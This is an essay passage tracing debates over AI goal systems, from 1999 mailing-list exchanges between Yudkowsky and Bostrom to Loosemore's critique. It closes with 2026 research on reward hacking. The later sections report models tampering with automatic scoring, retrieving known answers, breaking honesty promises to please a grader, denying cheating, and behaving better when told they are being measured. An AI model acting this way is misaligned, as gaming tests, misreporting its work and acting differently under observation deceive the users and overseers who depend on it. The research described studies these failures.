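The December version added that people can't tell what G is, but a superintelligence probably could and would probably act on it, so creating one is a good way to serve G.

The second and third steps are easy to check with an example in which action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 4 if some goal has value, and both are worth 0 if none does. With a 1% chance that some goal has value, the expected utility of A is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1, and that of B is 0.04. With a 90% chance, the figures are 9 and 3.6. A has the higher expected utility at any probability above zero, so the cancellation works and the machine doesn't need to know how likely it is that anything matters.

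But the values of 10 for A and 4 for B did not come from the argument. A machine that knows nothing about G has to consider the opposite goal too, under which A is worth −10 and B is worth −4. If it gives the two goals equal weight, both actions have an expected utility of 0, and it has no reason to choose either. If it thinks the first goal has a 60% chance of being the right one, then A is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, B is worth 0.8, and it prefers A again. That preference depends entirely on the 60%, which is a belief about what is valuable.

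Bostrom made this objection on 25 February, without the numbers. He said that no recommended action follows unless we already have some probabilistic knowledge of objective values. He added that, for all anyone knows, looking for those values might be horribly bad.

Yudkowsky thought he had such knowledge. Two days earlier, he had said that choices depend on differences in desirability, as a heat engine depends on a difference in temperature. He thought these differences in desirability existed because joy is more likely to be good than pain, and because greater intelligence is more likely to lead to a good future. In the formal version, he also gave an example of knowledge that applies to any goal. A machine may learn the heuristic that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, and can then conclude that it should think about G.

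That heuristic is reasonable for the goals people usually have. It fails if G is for machines to leave morality alone, and a blank slate contains no evidence that G resembles a human goal. (Bostrom later argued that almost any final goal would give an agent certain subgoals, but he assumed that the agent had a final goal.) So the derivation shows much less than Yudkowsky claimed. It shows that a machine that already has beliefs about what is likely to be good can act on them without being sure that anything is good.

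A machine also needs something to make it act on its calculations. McCarthy's advice taker needed a premise about what the man wanted, and another that turned a plan into an order. Yudkowsky tried to do without the first, but his machine still needs something like the second, a rule that it takes whichever action it calculates to be best. Without that rule, it could work out that A is better than B and then do nothing. Bostrom's second, related objection was that a rational agent maximises expected utility as its present preferences define it. If someone has considered the long-term consequences and would still most like to spend his life playing the video game Duke Nukem, then on this view it is rational for him to do that, and irrational to spend his life looking for objective values.

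On 24 March, Dan Fabulich disputed the first step. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* he pointed out that a goal might have value to one agent and to nobody else, and that this possibility does not cancel. His example was a machine that breaks him up for spare parts, which might be good for the machine and bad for him. Say that he gives the possibilities these chances, and that not building the machine is always worth 0:

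| Case | Chance | Value to Fabulich of building the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals have value for everyone | 10% | 10 |
| No goal has value | 60% | 0 |
| Goals have value only to particular agents | 30% | −20 |

The expected utility of building it is 1 + 0 − 6 = −5, so he should not build it. If he leaves out the third row, he should build it.

Yudkowsky answered a few hours later that the section Fabulich had read was out of date. He said the machine need only assume that one option is the most correct, and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This repairs the argument for the machine, but it no longer supports the conclusion that people ought to build it, because if the right choice is only right for the AI, Fabulich has no reason to help bring it about.

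### Goals as stored decisions

In December 1998, Brown suggested building a powerful tool instead of a self-improving being. The tool would have a single top-level goal, stop when it had achieved it, and be unable to rewrite itself while running. Yudkowsky, who still expected an AI to have a goal system, replied that the tool would probably need subgoals too, to break problems into parts. He also warned that programmers might write a tidy goal system and then find the machine making its decisions in some other way, because it is hard to distinguish a goal from a statement about a goal. He later stopped thinking of goals as a separate part of a mind.

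On the evening of 25 February, Yudkowsky asked the list to forget about objective morality and went further, claiming that he could write an AI with no initial goals and that superintelligences probably "don't have goal systems, period". He argued that a machine that can reason about its own reasoning, and form heuristics from experience, can make choices without a goal system. Its choices follow from its knowledge and heuristics, so they will change as it becomes more intelligent, even if only in the third decimal place of its priorities. He called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera".

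A few hours later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, he wrote that he had realised only that day that his design did not need a goal system. He now took a goal to be a stored piece of reasoning that saves a mind from working out the same thing again. For instance, a driver who tries to keep her tank at least a quarter full doesn't think through the consequences of running out of petrol every time she looks at the gauge. Her goal links a class of facts to a class of choices, and she would drop it without regret if she bought an electric car.

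Yudkowsky then imagined two machines. Bostrom's starts with the goal of maximising joy and no recorded justification for it. Yudkowsky's starts with no goal, but has reasons to think that the unknown goal is related to joy. At first they make almost exactly the same choices. Later each machine notices that its goal system is a slow and clumsy way to store decisions, and redesigns it. Yudkowsky's machine can rebuild its goal from the reasons for it. Bostrom's machine may conclude that its unexplained goal is an artefact of the old design and leave it out, and then its behaviour would be unpredictable. If it keeps the goal, it is stuck with an inferior system. In a summary posted half an hour later, Yudkowsky said that an arbitrary goal falls apart when damaged, while a goal with reasons spread throughout the system grows back.

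This is sensible engineering advice, and he admitted that his own machine might also shut down if it deleted the old system before translating its contents. But a goal that depends on reasons will change when the reasons do. If the machine decides that joy has nothing to do with what is good, it will stop pursuing joy, which is what someone who wanted it to pursue joy would fear. It is also unclear why Bostrom's machine would discard its goal. If it chooses between actions by asking which maximises joy, it should choose between designs the same way, and a design that leaves out joy does badly by that standard. On 25 February, Bostrom had replied to Brown's worry about a machine that improves its own goal system by asking, "Improve according to what standard?" For Yudkowsky's story to happen, the machine must either judge its own design by something other than its goal, such as speed or elegance,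 or make a mistake.

### Bostrom's commander

Bostrom replied to the claim about goal systems on 27 February. He took intelligent behaviour to mean smart, purposeful action, and he thought that explaining purposeful action meant describing the agent's goals and its plans for reaching them. On this view, anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. Yudkowsky had traced the mistake about goals to a mistaken view of human emotions, but Bostrom distinguished goals from emotions. He described a cold but shrewd military commander who feels nothing and does his job well, but who still has to know what outcome he is trying to achieve.

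Yudkowsky and Bostrom were largely talking about different things. Yudkowsky's claim was about the parts of a machine, and Bostrom's was mostly about how to describe what it does. For example, a chess program that plays only the ending of king and rook against a lone king could look up its move for each position in a table. Nothing in the table refers to checkmate, and the program makes no plans. But, as with Dennett's chess computer, an opponent will predict its moves best by assuming that it is trying to give checkmate, which it will always do within 16 moves. Yudkowsky could say that the program has no goals, only stored decisions, and Bostrom could say that it plainly has a goal, without the two disagreeing about anything the program does.

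Bostrom's commander is different, because what he knows depends on what is in his head. If the chess program is intelligent, it is a counterexample, since it acts with a purpose that it doesn't represent. Bostrom could answer that it isn't intelligent, because it can play only one ending. A machine that deals with unfamiliar problems can't have a stored answer to each of them. It has to predict the results of its actions and rank them, and it is hard to see how it could do this without representing those results in some way. I think this is a good reason to expect a general intelligence to have something like goals, but the reason is practical and doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

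Yudkowsky and Bostrom still disagreed about stability. Yudkowsky expected a machine's choices to change as it learned more, with no part of the machine exempt from change, whereas Bostrom expected its fundamental values to stay the same while everything else about it improved.

### Whether reasoning can change a fundamental value

Bostrom held that people rationally revise their lesser values in light of their more fundamental ones, but have nothing deeper by which to revise the fundamental ones. On 28 February he allowed that fundamental values can change too, though not by deliberate choice, except in one special case that involved scanning minds. Yudkowsky answered the same day that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and finally to "do what is right".

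Bostrom replied on 1 March that people's values may change at puberty, but nobody chooses that change. He argued that the values people call fundamental are often closer to official policies, since few would suffer torment and death for them. He also argued that when someone finds that two of her values conflict, she settles on a weighted mixture of them, so neither was fundamental by itself. He added that "do what is right" sounded vacuous.

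Yudkowsky defended it the next day by saying that he would give up the Singularity if he thought it was wrong, so doing right ranked higher. Doing right does rank higher, but "do what is right" is the unknown goal G again, and he can't use it to choose between two actions until something else determines which of them is right.

Yudkowsky also asked which parts of a mind Bostrom meant, and denied that any part is both unchanging and in charge of choosing goals. Bostrom answered on 3 March with the example of RatioBot, a robot in a small two-dimensional world on a computer screen. One of its two components is a long list that assigns a numerical value to every possible state of the world. The other simulates every sequence of ten moves, looks up the value of the state each one leads to, and carries out the best sequence. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences.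 A smarter version, RatioBotII, has a third component that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. If the best state is 30 moves away, on the far side of a doorway, it might set the subgoal of reaching the doorway. The subgoals change all the time, but the robot's fundamental values, which are the ones on the list, stay the same.

RatioBot shows that a machine could have fundamental values in Bostrom's sense, so Yudkowsky's denial is false as a claim about every possible mind. But RatioBot is a toy example, and even a screen of 100 cells, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ states, far too many to list. A larger machine would need a compact rule for estimating how good a state is, and would have to apply it to states nobody considered when writing the rule. If the machine learned the rule from experience, its values and its knowledge might be hard to separate, which is closer to what Yudkowsky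 meant.

Yudkowsky objected that human minds do not work like RatioBot. He argued that people have innate desires, which don't change, and purposes, which can override those desires. In his account, a person believes in a purpose to some degree, as with any other proposition, and drops it if its justification fails. He asked Bostrom whether he would change his own values if vastly superior minds all turned out to share them exactly, except that their list included "happy" but not "blissful".

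Bostrom agreed on 4 March that RatioBot is unlike a person. He said he might conclude that he had misdescribed what he wanted, since it takes a lot of introspection to say what one would want if one could have anything. When Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's values were *true*, Bostrom said he did not understand the question.

Bostrom's answer about bliss is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test, because whenever someone reasons her way to a new fundamental value, he can say that she has only found out what she valued all along. Yudkowsky gave good examples of people changing their purposes for reasons, but each reason depends on something else the person cares about or believes to be right. Neither described a case in which reasoning changed a value without relying on another value. Yudkowsky thought that programmed goals would change no matter what people did to prevent it. Bostrom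 called this an open question and mentioned that the roboticist Hans Moravec disagreed with Yudkowsky.

### What the machine would be made of

Most of this could apply to a mind built in any way, but the members of the list also disagreed about how one would be built. Hal Finney expected machines to use human methods on a much larger scale. In a post of 7 September 1998 (in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he imagined computers with problem-solving heuristics about as powerful as those people use. He thought it plausible that if their total computing power grew to thousands, millions and billions of times that of humanity, their problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that, even if so, computing power would double perhaps every two years at its current rate of growth, which might be too slow for the sudden change Vinge had in mind.

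Finney's estimate is fair for work that divides into many separate problems, because a million times the computing power can solve a million times as many of them. The estimate is much too high for a single problem whose difficulty grows exponentially with its size, such as the travelling salesman problem.

On 9 January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that "the logic we know is only an approximation to the truth", just as Euclid's geometry was a superb but untrue theory of physical space. He thought this logic worked as a high-level description of our surroundings, but not for the laws of physics, consciousness or the meaning of life. The comparison doesn't support him very well, because when physicists gave up Euclid's geometry for space, they adopted another geometry, whose theorems mathematicians prove with the same logic as before. His view is also hard to reconcile with the derivation he posted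 six weeks later, which uses ordinary logic to reach a conclusion about the meaning of life.

On 26 February, Billy Brown predicted that a self-improving machine would eventually find ways of making decisions that work better than ours and are completely alien to us. He suggested a combination of conventional AI, neural networks, populations of genetic algorithms (programs that improve by mutation and selection) and quantum computers. Bostrom replied that none of this was a change in fundamental values.

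Brown, however, was worried about interpretation, and had pointed out a day earlier that people who accept the same principles argue about what they imply. A machine might extend "harming humans is wrong" to all living things, combine it with a permission to use force against murderers, and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. It could also interpret its old principles differently if it adopted a new way of making decisions. Bostrom suggested giving the machine a desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. This proposal matters in the later dispute over whether a machine told to make people happy would settle for smiling faces.

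On 1 March Brown argued that the answer depends on the architecture. He described Yudkowsky's AI as a pure reasoning engine, with only data and chains of argument. He said such an AI would never accept a system of basic moral axioms as more than a working hypothesis, because nobody can prove one. He placed human minds somewhere in the middle and could imagine others that would be easy to control. But he thought that the more flexibly a mind reasons, the harder it is to influence for long. His evidence was that bright, open-minded people tend to change their views unpredictably. People did not get their values from a designer, so this may not apply to machines.

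On 1 September 1999, Eugene Leitl told the list that AI coded by hand would never become relevant. He thought people could instead set the conditions for an intelligent machine to emerge through greatly accelerated evolution. Evolution had produced minds without any understanding of how they worked, so programmers would not need that understanding either. He also called such a machine very dangerous to build.

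AlphaZero later supported part of this, because nobody wrote its chess heuristics. However, people did write the search it used, and its training adjusted a single network instead of breeding a population. Leitl also claimed, without argument, that the initial conditions do not affect the final result. If that were true, it would make no difference whether programmers followed Bostrom and gave the machine fundamental values or followed Yudkowsky and gave it reasons.

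### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By 14 September 2000, Yudkowsky had partly changed his position. He still said that an AI does not need initial goals in order to run, but he now thought programmers could give it default goals in case life turned out to have no objective meaning. He defined a goal as a mental image, and said a mind has that goal if it makes its decisions so that the outcome it predicts matches the image. Bostrom's commander would satisfy this definition. Yudkowsky still wanted no low-level "goal" objects in the program, and thought such a rigid system could easily be dangerous.

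Nine months later he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work on goal design. It discussed how to make machines benefit people and not harm them once they are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He ruled out any method that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods would fail in the long run. One of his examples, which fits Bostrom's account of values, is an imaginary planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side would cause fewer, so evidence could settle the matter. But he kept part of his earlier view. An ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

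In 2008 he wrote a series of posts about this change, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that he had once believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was, and therefore that nobody on Earth had a justified conflict of interest over it. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, what mattered in the end was that he began working full-time on the technical question of how to put a morality into an AI. A summary in LessWrong's *SEQ RERUN* series adds that he first took up Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which gave him a line of retreat and let him reconsider his views on ethics gradually.

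He gave the Extropians little credit or blame. In December 2004 he wrote on another mailing list, SL4, that he would have been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences even if people on the Extropians list had not pressed him. He blamed his parents and others for repeating that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, which he thought had pushed him towards the opposite mistake. People's memories of why they changed their minds are not very reliable, and Bostrom had posted the main objection to the derivation in February 1999.

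In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky blamed AI's failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, whether deduction, induction or parallel processing. He thought a mind needed many specialised parts that depend on each other, and he regretted that later programs had not reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics. But he now described the full human kind of intelligence as reasoning backward from a desired outcome to the actions that would produce it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wanted a self-modifying goal system to keep a well-specified part of itself unchanged as it rewrote the rest.

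## Whether arguments about dangerous AI assume a logical machine

In the best-known warnings about superintelligence, people give a machine a harmless goal and it pursues the goal in a way that nobody wanted. Gary Marcus, in the New Yorker in 2012, imagined a computer told to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Muehlhauser described a similar machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that such stories seem plausible only to people who assume that an intelligent machine must be a kind of logic engine. If he was right, a superintelligence that reasoned by heuristics would not be dangerous in this way.

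### Two designs for a mind

Richard Loosemore of Wells College called the assumed design "Canonical Logical AI". Its basic units are symbols that each stand for something in the world. The machine combines them into statements, gives each statement some degree of truth, and derives further statements by rules that preserve truth. A symbol has no inner workings that could make combinations of symbols behave unpredictably. The machine's goal system stores goals as statements, breaks them into subgoals and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

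This definition covers more than deduction from axioms, because the degrees of truth can be probabilities. It also allows neural networks in supporting roles. A Canonical Logical AI could use one to recognise faces, for example, as long as its core still worked with symbols.

In the alternative, which he called "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", many simple units adjust to one another until they settle into a stable pattern. A single unit need not represent anything. The links between units act as weak constraints, each of which influences the result but can be outweighed by the others. For example, someone reading "feed the c?t" in a smudged note might see the unclear letter as slightly more like an "o" than an "a". The other words are stronger evidence for "a", so she reads "cat" without noticing any conflict. Loosemore expected goals to work in the same way. The wish to make people happy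 would be one influence among a great many, and others, such as the knowledge that people object to being drugged, would count against the drip.

He also pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion human beings, in his view, already ran on weak constraints. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls the behaviour of logical machines inevitable. It is weaker evidence about how a superintelligence that ran on weak constraints would behave, because no human is superintelligent.

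### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

The main argument concerns what the happiness machine does when its makers object. Loosemore thought that the people who tell these stories had kept one feature of the simplest logic programs, which never doubt a conclusion once they have reached it. Such a machine may give a conclusion a probability of 80%, but it never considers that the reasoning behind the 80% might have gone wrong. He called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version on LessWrong, gave the argument most fully. It goes roughly like this:

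1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it often has to cut a search short.
2. Its makers tell it that the plan to drug everyone is the result of such a failure, and the evidence that they are right is overwhelming.
3. A coherent intelligence with overwhelming evidence of an error in its reasoning would reconsider.
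4. The machine in the story goes ahead anyway, so it is not coherent.
5. A machine that ignored evidence like this would have done so all through its development, and could never have become superintelligent.

He added that a logical machine clever enough to notice the contradiction would probably recommend its own redesign as a swarm system.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because any finite machine has to use methods that sometimes fail. The fifth also has some force, because a machine that ignored evidence about steel would build bridges that fell down, and it would not be a threat for long. The second premise is the weak point, because it is unclear whose "failure" it refers to. This problem had already come up in an older dispute about smiling faces.

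### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make a superintelligence care about people. Its builders would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire that recognition as the reward that shapes its behaviour. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard found this inconsistent, because a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley face from a person.

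In a June 2006 email exchange, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any program can tell a smiley from a photograph of a person by comparing the pixels, but whether the two belong in the same category depends on a rule that the pictures do not contain. He imagined training a machine on three human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". The machine is then shown two more human smiles and three smileys. It could have learned the rule "a smiling person" or the rule "a curve that turns up at the ends, below two dots". Both rules sort the fifteen training pictures perfectly, but the first accepts only the two human smiles among the new pictures, while the second accepts all five. Greater intelligence would not make the machine switch from the second rule to the first, because the second makes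 no mistakes on the training pictures.

Hibbard answered that he had never proposed any particular kind of network. By reinforcement learning he meant any process that learns from rewards, which in his view included evolution and the human brain. He also pointed out that people widely agree about what counts as a human being, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. By then he had given up hard-wiring and wanted the machine to keep learning to recognise people and their emotions. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur with the approval used to train the machine, which would lead to tiny loudspeakers chirping approval instead of smileys.

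In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky went further, arguing that even if the learned rule excluded every smiley and smiling doll, the machine would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. The machine wouldn't have to misclassify anything for this to happen, because the builders wanted happiness but rewarded smiles, and a machine can produce smiles without happiness.

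Programmers could also make the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might achieve more by rewiring their brains than by improving its code. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other instruction, and argued that a programmer could easily rank it near the bottom.

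The two men had different designs in mind. "Ask first, and stop if the answer is no" is a restriction on what the machine may do, and rewiring the programmers without asking breaks it. "Make the programmers as satisfied as possible" is an instruction to maximize a quantity, and rewiring them might increase it more than anything else would. Loosemore is right that builders could choose the restriction. They would still have to specify which actions need permission, because a machine cannot ask before every word it says, and the way it describes a plan may affect the answer.

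The smile machine learned its rule from examples, so its flaw does not come from formal logic. Loosemore could still classify it as a Canonical Logical AI, since his definition allows a neural network to do the recognising. But Yudkowsky's argument assumes a machine that searches hard for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. The rest of such a machine need not work with symbols either, since AlphaZero searches this way in chess using learned heuristics. These stories therefore assume that the machine maximises something, which it could do with any form of reasoning in this dispute.

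### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Loosemore had argued online before the paper appeared that a machine unable to distinguish pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to know which end of a weapon to point at its enemies. Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong in 2013 with the slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In his view, a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but would act on that understanding only if its goal gave it a reason to.

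The builders could instead give the machine the goal of doing what they meant, as Bostrom had suggested in 1999. Bensinger objected that the builders have to put this goal into an early version of the machine, which may not yet understand what people mean, and that they can't ask the later superintelligence how to do it. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could work out the right one, but it would have no reason to adopt it.

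Readers of the LessWrong version of the paper made similar replies. In the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one of them denied that Yudkowsky believed in the doctrine. The machine in his stories listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and understands that its makers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nothing in the goal refers to what they want. Another reader suggested that the real assumption was "value infallibility", since a machine can doubt all its conclusions without treating its goal as something that could be false.

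A numerical example shows why doubt does not help. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximise a score from 0 to 100 that it calculates from people's brain chemistry. Ordinary life scores 60 and the drip would score 95. When its makers protest, the machine concludes that there is a 10% chance that its plan contains a mistake and would score 0. The expected score of the drip is then 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, which is still above 60, so the machine goes ahead. A second machine scores outcomes by how well they match what its makers meant by happiness. After the protests, it thinks there is only a 1% chance that they meant the drip. Even if the drip would score 95 in that case, its expected score is less than 1, so the machine drops the plan. Both machines doubt themselves and respond sensibly to evidence. They behave differently because the protests are evidence about the second machine's goal, but only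 weak evidence about whether the first machine's plan will work.

The second premise of Loosemore's argument therefore fails for the first machine. The machine's makers have overwhelming evidence that they wrote the wrong goal, but hardly any that the machine reasoned badly from that goal. The fifth premise also fails, because a machine can ignore its makers' intentions throughout its development and still learn physics.

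Loosemore answered that he had invented the doctrine as a short name for behaviour that Yudkowsky and others openly predicted, in which a machine sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that the reading is wrong. A reader of *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* noticed that he had described it in two ways. In the first, the machine does something foolish because it believes that its conclusion is correct, and in the second, it realises that the act is foolish but does it anyway because of how it is programmed. Only the first machine has a false belief about itself, but Loosemore saw no substantial difference between the two and said that he meant something close to the second. The second machine does not contradict itself, just as an employee does not contradict herself when she knows that her manager wanted a long report but sends a short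 one because she would rather go home.

His argument is stronger where the goal is to make people happy in the ordinary sense. People's protests are then strong evidence that the drip does not achieve the goal, and a machine that ignored them would be making the error he describes. A reader in the same discussion thought that the two sides had different ideas of a goal. One side imagined a complete specification, and the other a rough goal whose details the machine fills in by investigating and asking. The dangerous cases are those in which builders intend the rough kind but end up with a precise specification of something else.

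Loosemore also proposed removing the final goal's special status and relying on huge numbers of constraints from context. This part of his argument holds up, because an error in one of thousands of minor considerations does limited harm, whereas an error in a machine's only measure affects everything it does. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 1999, when he claimed that a goal with reasons spread throughout a system recovers after damage. But if training repeatedly rewards the wrong thing, thousands of constraints may all be wrong in the same way. Humans are swarm intelligences too, and some are confidence tricksters, who understand very well what their victims want and exploit them anyway.

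### Models that know what the user wanted

Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's second design than to his first. They are neural networks whose concepts are spread over many units, and nobody writes their goals as statements or gives them a formula for happiness. The order in which they are trained also weakens Bensinger's point about timing. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people mean, and only then train it to behave in particular ways. So a developer can now refer to human intentions while training a system that already represents them fairly well. Experiments are needed to determine whether the system then acts on those intentions.

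The relevant experiments concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the task's designer did not intend. In older examples, the program did not understand the task. One program learned to collect points by driving a boat in circles instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race. That explanation does not fit the models described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave OpenAI's o3 and other models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring, and the models sometimes tampered with the scoring or found a stored answer instead of solving the problem. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

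METR then changed the instructions on one task, running o3 20 times with each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 80% of runs. The figure was also 80% when the instructions included "please do not cheat", 95% when they asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when they presented the work as a contribution to Alzheimer's research. With only 20 runs per version, the differences between these figures mean little, but o3 planned to exploit the scoring in most runs of every version.

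This was far from typical of o3. Across one large set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs, although on one task in another set o3 did it every time. METR also acknowledges that a model may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair, and that the Alzheimer's story was contrived enough for o3 to see through. People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

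These results are strong evidence against Loosemore's third premise as a claim about intelligent systems in general. o3 could recognise that a plan went against the user's wishes, and it had no logical core that made it proceed, but it often did so anyway. The results do not show why. METR's evaluations did not reward o3 for a high score, so it may have been repeating habits that were rewarded in training, without having anything that should be called a goal.

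### Belief about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish habit from the pursuit of reward. They studied versions of o3 saved at different points during training, before any safety training. They reasoned that changing a model's beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, would change its behaviour if it was pursuing reward but not if it was acting from habit.

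The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, because describing the grader in the prompt might have revealed that the task was a test. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

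| What the documents claimed | Earlier version of o3 | Later version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing; the leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |

Both versions of the model broke the promise more often in the first row than in the second, and the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. A model that cared mainly about the leadership's wishes would have broken it more often in the second. The later version was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty in that case is poor evidence that it valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend across 14 coding evaluations involving harmless matters of programming style. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the model's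 preference between them changed little over training.

The experiment also bears on Loosemore's fifth premise, that a machine with this flaw would stay too stupid to be dangerous. Here the flaw grew during training meant to make the model more capable. But these versions lacked the safety training that the finished o3 had, so the figures don't show how the released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues also think a model may seek reward in some situations and not in others. For example, a coding assistant may follow the grader in programming tasks but the user in ordinary conversation, unlike a machine that would rearrange the galaxy to raise a single number.

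### Results from later in 2026

Newer models still exploit their scoring, but some do so far less than others. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A denial is harder to interpret than o3's frank "no", because the model may be hiding what it did or may not regard it as cheating.

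Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited its scoring in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All of these are large neural networks, so the contrast between logical and swarm designs can't explain such a wide range. Differences in training are a more likely explanation. That is encouraging for developers who want to reduce the behaviour, but it contradicts Loosemore's prediction that swarm systems would be inherently stable.

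The rates also depend on the test. Opus 5.5's rate was 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate mentioned in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, but nearly three times the model's rate on Gray Swan's tracker. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 20 coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the reward-hacking problem that users reported in earlier ones. But Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which another model reviewed 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

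Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models commit more violations. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations generally became more common with each release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out, but that the rates depend on which loopholes each task leaves open. Rogero calls the evidence mixed in his survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is on Yudkowsky's side of the old dispute.

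A low rate may also have more than one cause. METR had warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have taken the extra line as a hint about what the testers wanted, in which case it was doing what Loosemore expected of an intelligent machine. Or it may have behaved better because it believed it was being measured. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the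 model's beliefs about the testers' wishes separately from its beliefs about being measured.

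## Whether a mind made of heuristics would have coherent goals

A mind made of learned habits might never pursue one goal in every situation, as the machines in stories about superintelligence do. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut in one run out of three, for example, is behaving badly, but it isn't pursuing one goal consistently. People who expect such a mind to become coherent eventually usually rely on a coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences needlessly loses things it values, and a capable agent would notice these losses and make its preferences consistent.

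### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose a program buys flour for a bakery. It prefers mill A to mill B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay £1 to move its contract to a mill it prefers. It starts under contract with A. It pays £1 to switch to C, another £1 to switch from C to B, and a third to switch from B back to A. It now has the contract it began with and £3 less, and it would make the same trades again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

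In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistent preferences amount to when outcomes are uncertain. They set four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal in value.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
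- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

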